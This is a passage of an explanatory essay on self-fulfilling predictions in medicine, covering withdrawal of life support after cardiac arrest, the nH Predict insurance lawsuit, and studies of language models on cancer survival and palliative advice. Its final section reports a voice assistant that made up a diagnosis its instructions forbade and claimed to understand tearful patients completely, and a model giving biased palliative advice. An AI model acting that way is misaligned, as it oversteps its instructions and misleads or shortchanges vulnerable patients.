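The same thing can happen when doctors never start a treatment, so people who accept the equivalence thesis should worry about both cases. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a 2025 article, describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whom a model gives at least a 10% chance of survival. If the model predicts a lower chance for stem-cell transplant recipients, they stop getting ECMO. The machines may later improve enough to help these patients, but the hospital will have no results showing that they would benefit.

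### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

Doctors made self-fulfilling predictions long before they had software. Many patients resuscitated from cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and most deaths among them follow a decision to withdraw life support because recovery seems unlikely. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review 1,431 such deaths at one American centre, including some from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts studied each case, and each estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

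| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert agreed | All experts agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or more | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The study's main result, 63.8%, depends on the most optimistic expert in each group and a very low threshold. Some patients would reasonably refuse weeks of intensive care for a 1% chance of recovery, especially since "recovery" included being conscious but dependent on others. But the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. The study suggests that some patients lost a real chance of recovery, but it can't show how many would have lived.

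*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026), a German study, found less cause for concern. It followed 101 patients who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors didn't withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A third of them had a good outcome after a year. In the first week, some of these patients had signs that doctors associate with a hopeless prognosis. Five of the 29 tested had neither pupil nor corneal reflexes, and 2 of 19 had severely abnormal brain activity.

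Waiting and combining tests removed these errors. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had at least two bad signs, and none had a good outcome. With so few patients, the true rate of good outcomes could be as high as about 20%. But Goetze and colleagues cite larger studies from South Korea and Italy that also found no false predictions when two signs agreed.

Goetze and colleagues also examined 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew life support early. The signs in these patients were as bad as, or worse than, those in patients who continued treatment and did badly. This is good evidence that doctors at the German hospitals weren't often withdrawing life support from people who would have recovered. They also tended to wait longer than doctors at the American centre. Half of the German patients with a known date of death died more than 11 days after the cardiac arrest,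 whereas half of the American centre's withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within about three days.

### Finding mistakes that look like correct predictions

Doctors usually find out when they have wrongly continued treatment, because the patient dies after weeks of suffering in intensive care or survives in a condition she would have hated. If they wrongly stop treatment, the patient dies as they expected, and they don't see the mistake. They therefore remember many patients whom they treated for too long and hardly any for whom they stopped too soon. A model trained on their records will probably have the same bias, because the records include the deaths but may not indicate that some happened because treatment stopped.

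One way to find these mistakes is to continue treatment for a fixed period regardless of the prediction. The German study was a weaker test because it excluded patients whose doctors stopped treatment early, and most wrong decisions to stop would be among those patients. Another way is to hide the prediction from doctors until they know the outcome. Both methods expose some patients to treatment that will probably fail, so the case for either is strongest when families agree and the prognosis is uncertain.

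In their 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial in which some clinicians have access to the model and others don't. Researchers can then compare survival between the two groups without having to decide which deaths were avoidable. Comparing survival before and after a hospital adopts the model is cheaper, but other treatments may have changed at the same time.

Developers can also train the model to estimate how long a patient would live with the treatment and without it, rather than how long similar patients lived under whatever care they got. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2026 article, suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and using data from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. These patients may be younger or stronger than the rest, however, which would make treatment look more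 effective than it is. The approach would also help only if hospitals recorded why treatment stopped.

### Insurers and nH Predict

An insurer can end care by refusing to pay for it, without persuading a doctor that the care is useless. The insurer in the discussion of double effect was hypothetical, but families have accused UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, of similar conduct. nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long patients will need care in a nursing home or elsewhere after leaving hospital.

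In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, the families allege that the company used these estimates to override doctors and cut off payment for elderly patients' care. They also allege that the company knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide to planning care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The insurer had said in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must give the other evidence. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

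The 90% is the alleged share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The 99,800 refusals that nobody appealed might include thousands of mistakes or very few. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is almost certainly too high as an error rate for all refusals. But if so few people appeal, most wrongly refused patients will never be counted.

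Predictions of how long care will last can also be self-fulfilling. If an insurer stops paying on day 17 because a model predicted 17 days, most patients will leave on day 17, and the prediction will look accurate. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, told the programme's private insurers that they couldn't end this kind of care based on an algorithm's prediction alone.

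### Language models on prognosis and palliative care

Patients can now ask a chatbot how long they have to live. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw et al., 2026) compares GPT-5.6-Sol with statistical models trained specifically to predict survival, using records from two groups of American patients with five types of cancer. In one group, GPT-5.6-Sol's average error was 2.35 years for lung cancer, compared with 2.16 for the specialised model, and 5.5 years for prostate cancer, compared with 6.6.

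It was consistently worse at predicting which patients would live longer. Given two patients with prostate cancer, it ranked them correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for the specialised model. It also tended to underestimate longer-term survival in nearly every cancer. Underestimates could lead to too little treatment. A woman who expects to live for three years, when eight is more realistic, may refuse a treatment whose benefits take five years to appear.

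Zambrano Chaves and colleagues didn't test whether the estimates were worse for some demographic groups. Such a difference could do lasting damage, because a group that has had poor care will also have poor survival in the records. If doctors then withhold effective treatment from these patients because a model predicts they will die, their survival will stay poor and seem to confirm the prediction.

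In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2025) looked for bias in the advice of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They wrote 84 pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's age, ethnicity or diagnosis. In one pair, a doctor asks whether to prescribe opioids for a dying patient in severe pain, who is 30 in one version and 90 in the other. Three palliative care physicians compared the answers and reported bias in 26% of their ratings. Their most common concern was that the advice might lead a doctor to withhold care from one of the patients. In the opioid case, that would mean leaving a dying person in pain, which is different from sparing them an unwanted treatment.

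The physicians often disagreed about which answers were biased. At least one found bias in 57% of the pairs, but a majority did in only 15%. The study is decent evidence that the model sometimes gave worse advice about some groups, but weak evidence of how often. It did not compare the model's answers with doctors' answers, and newer models may behave differently.

A language model can also ask about a patient's wishes without predicting anything. Rahman and colleagues tested a voice assistant with 55 older patients in an emergency department. It asked five questions, including what a good day looks like and what would matter most if time became short. Forty-nine patients completed the conversation, which took about four and a half minutes on average. They rated how well the assistant heard and understood them at 4.25 out of 5, compared with 4.49 for their doctors, a difference that chance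 could explain.

In one conversation, the assistant made up a diagnosis, although its instructions forbade diagnosis. When some patients became tearful, it told them that it completely understood, a phrase doctors learn to avoid. Rahman and colleagues measured whether patients accepted the conversation, so a further trial would need to test whether doctors used the patients' answers and whether patients got care closer to what they wanted.
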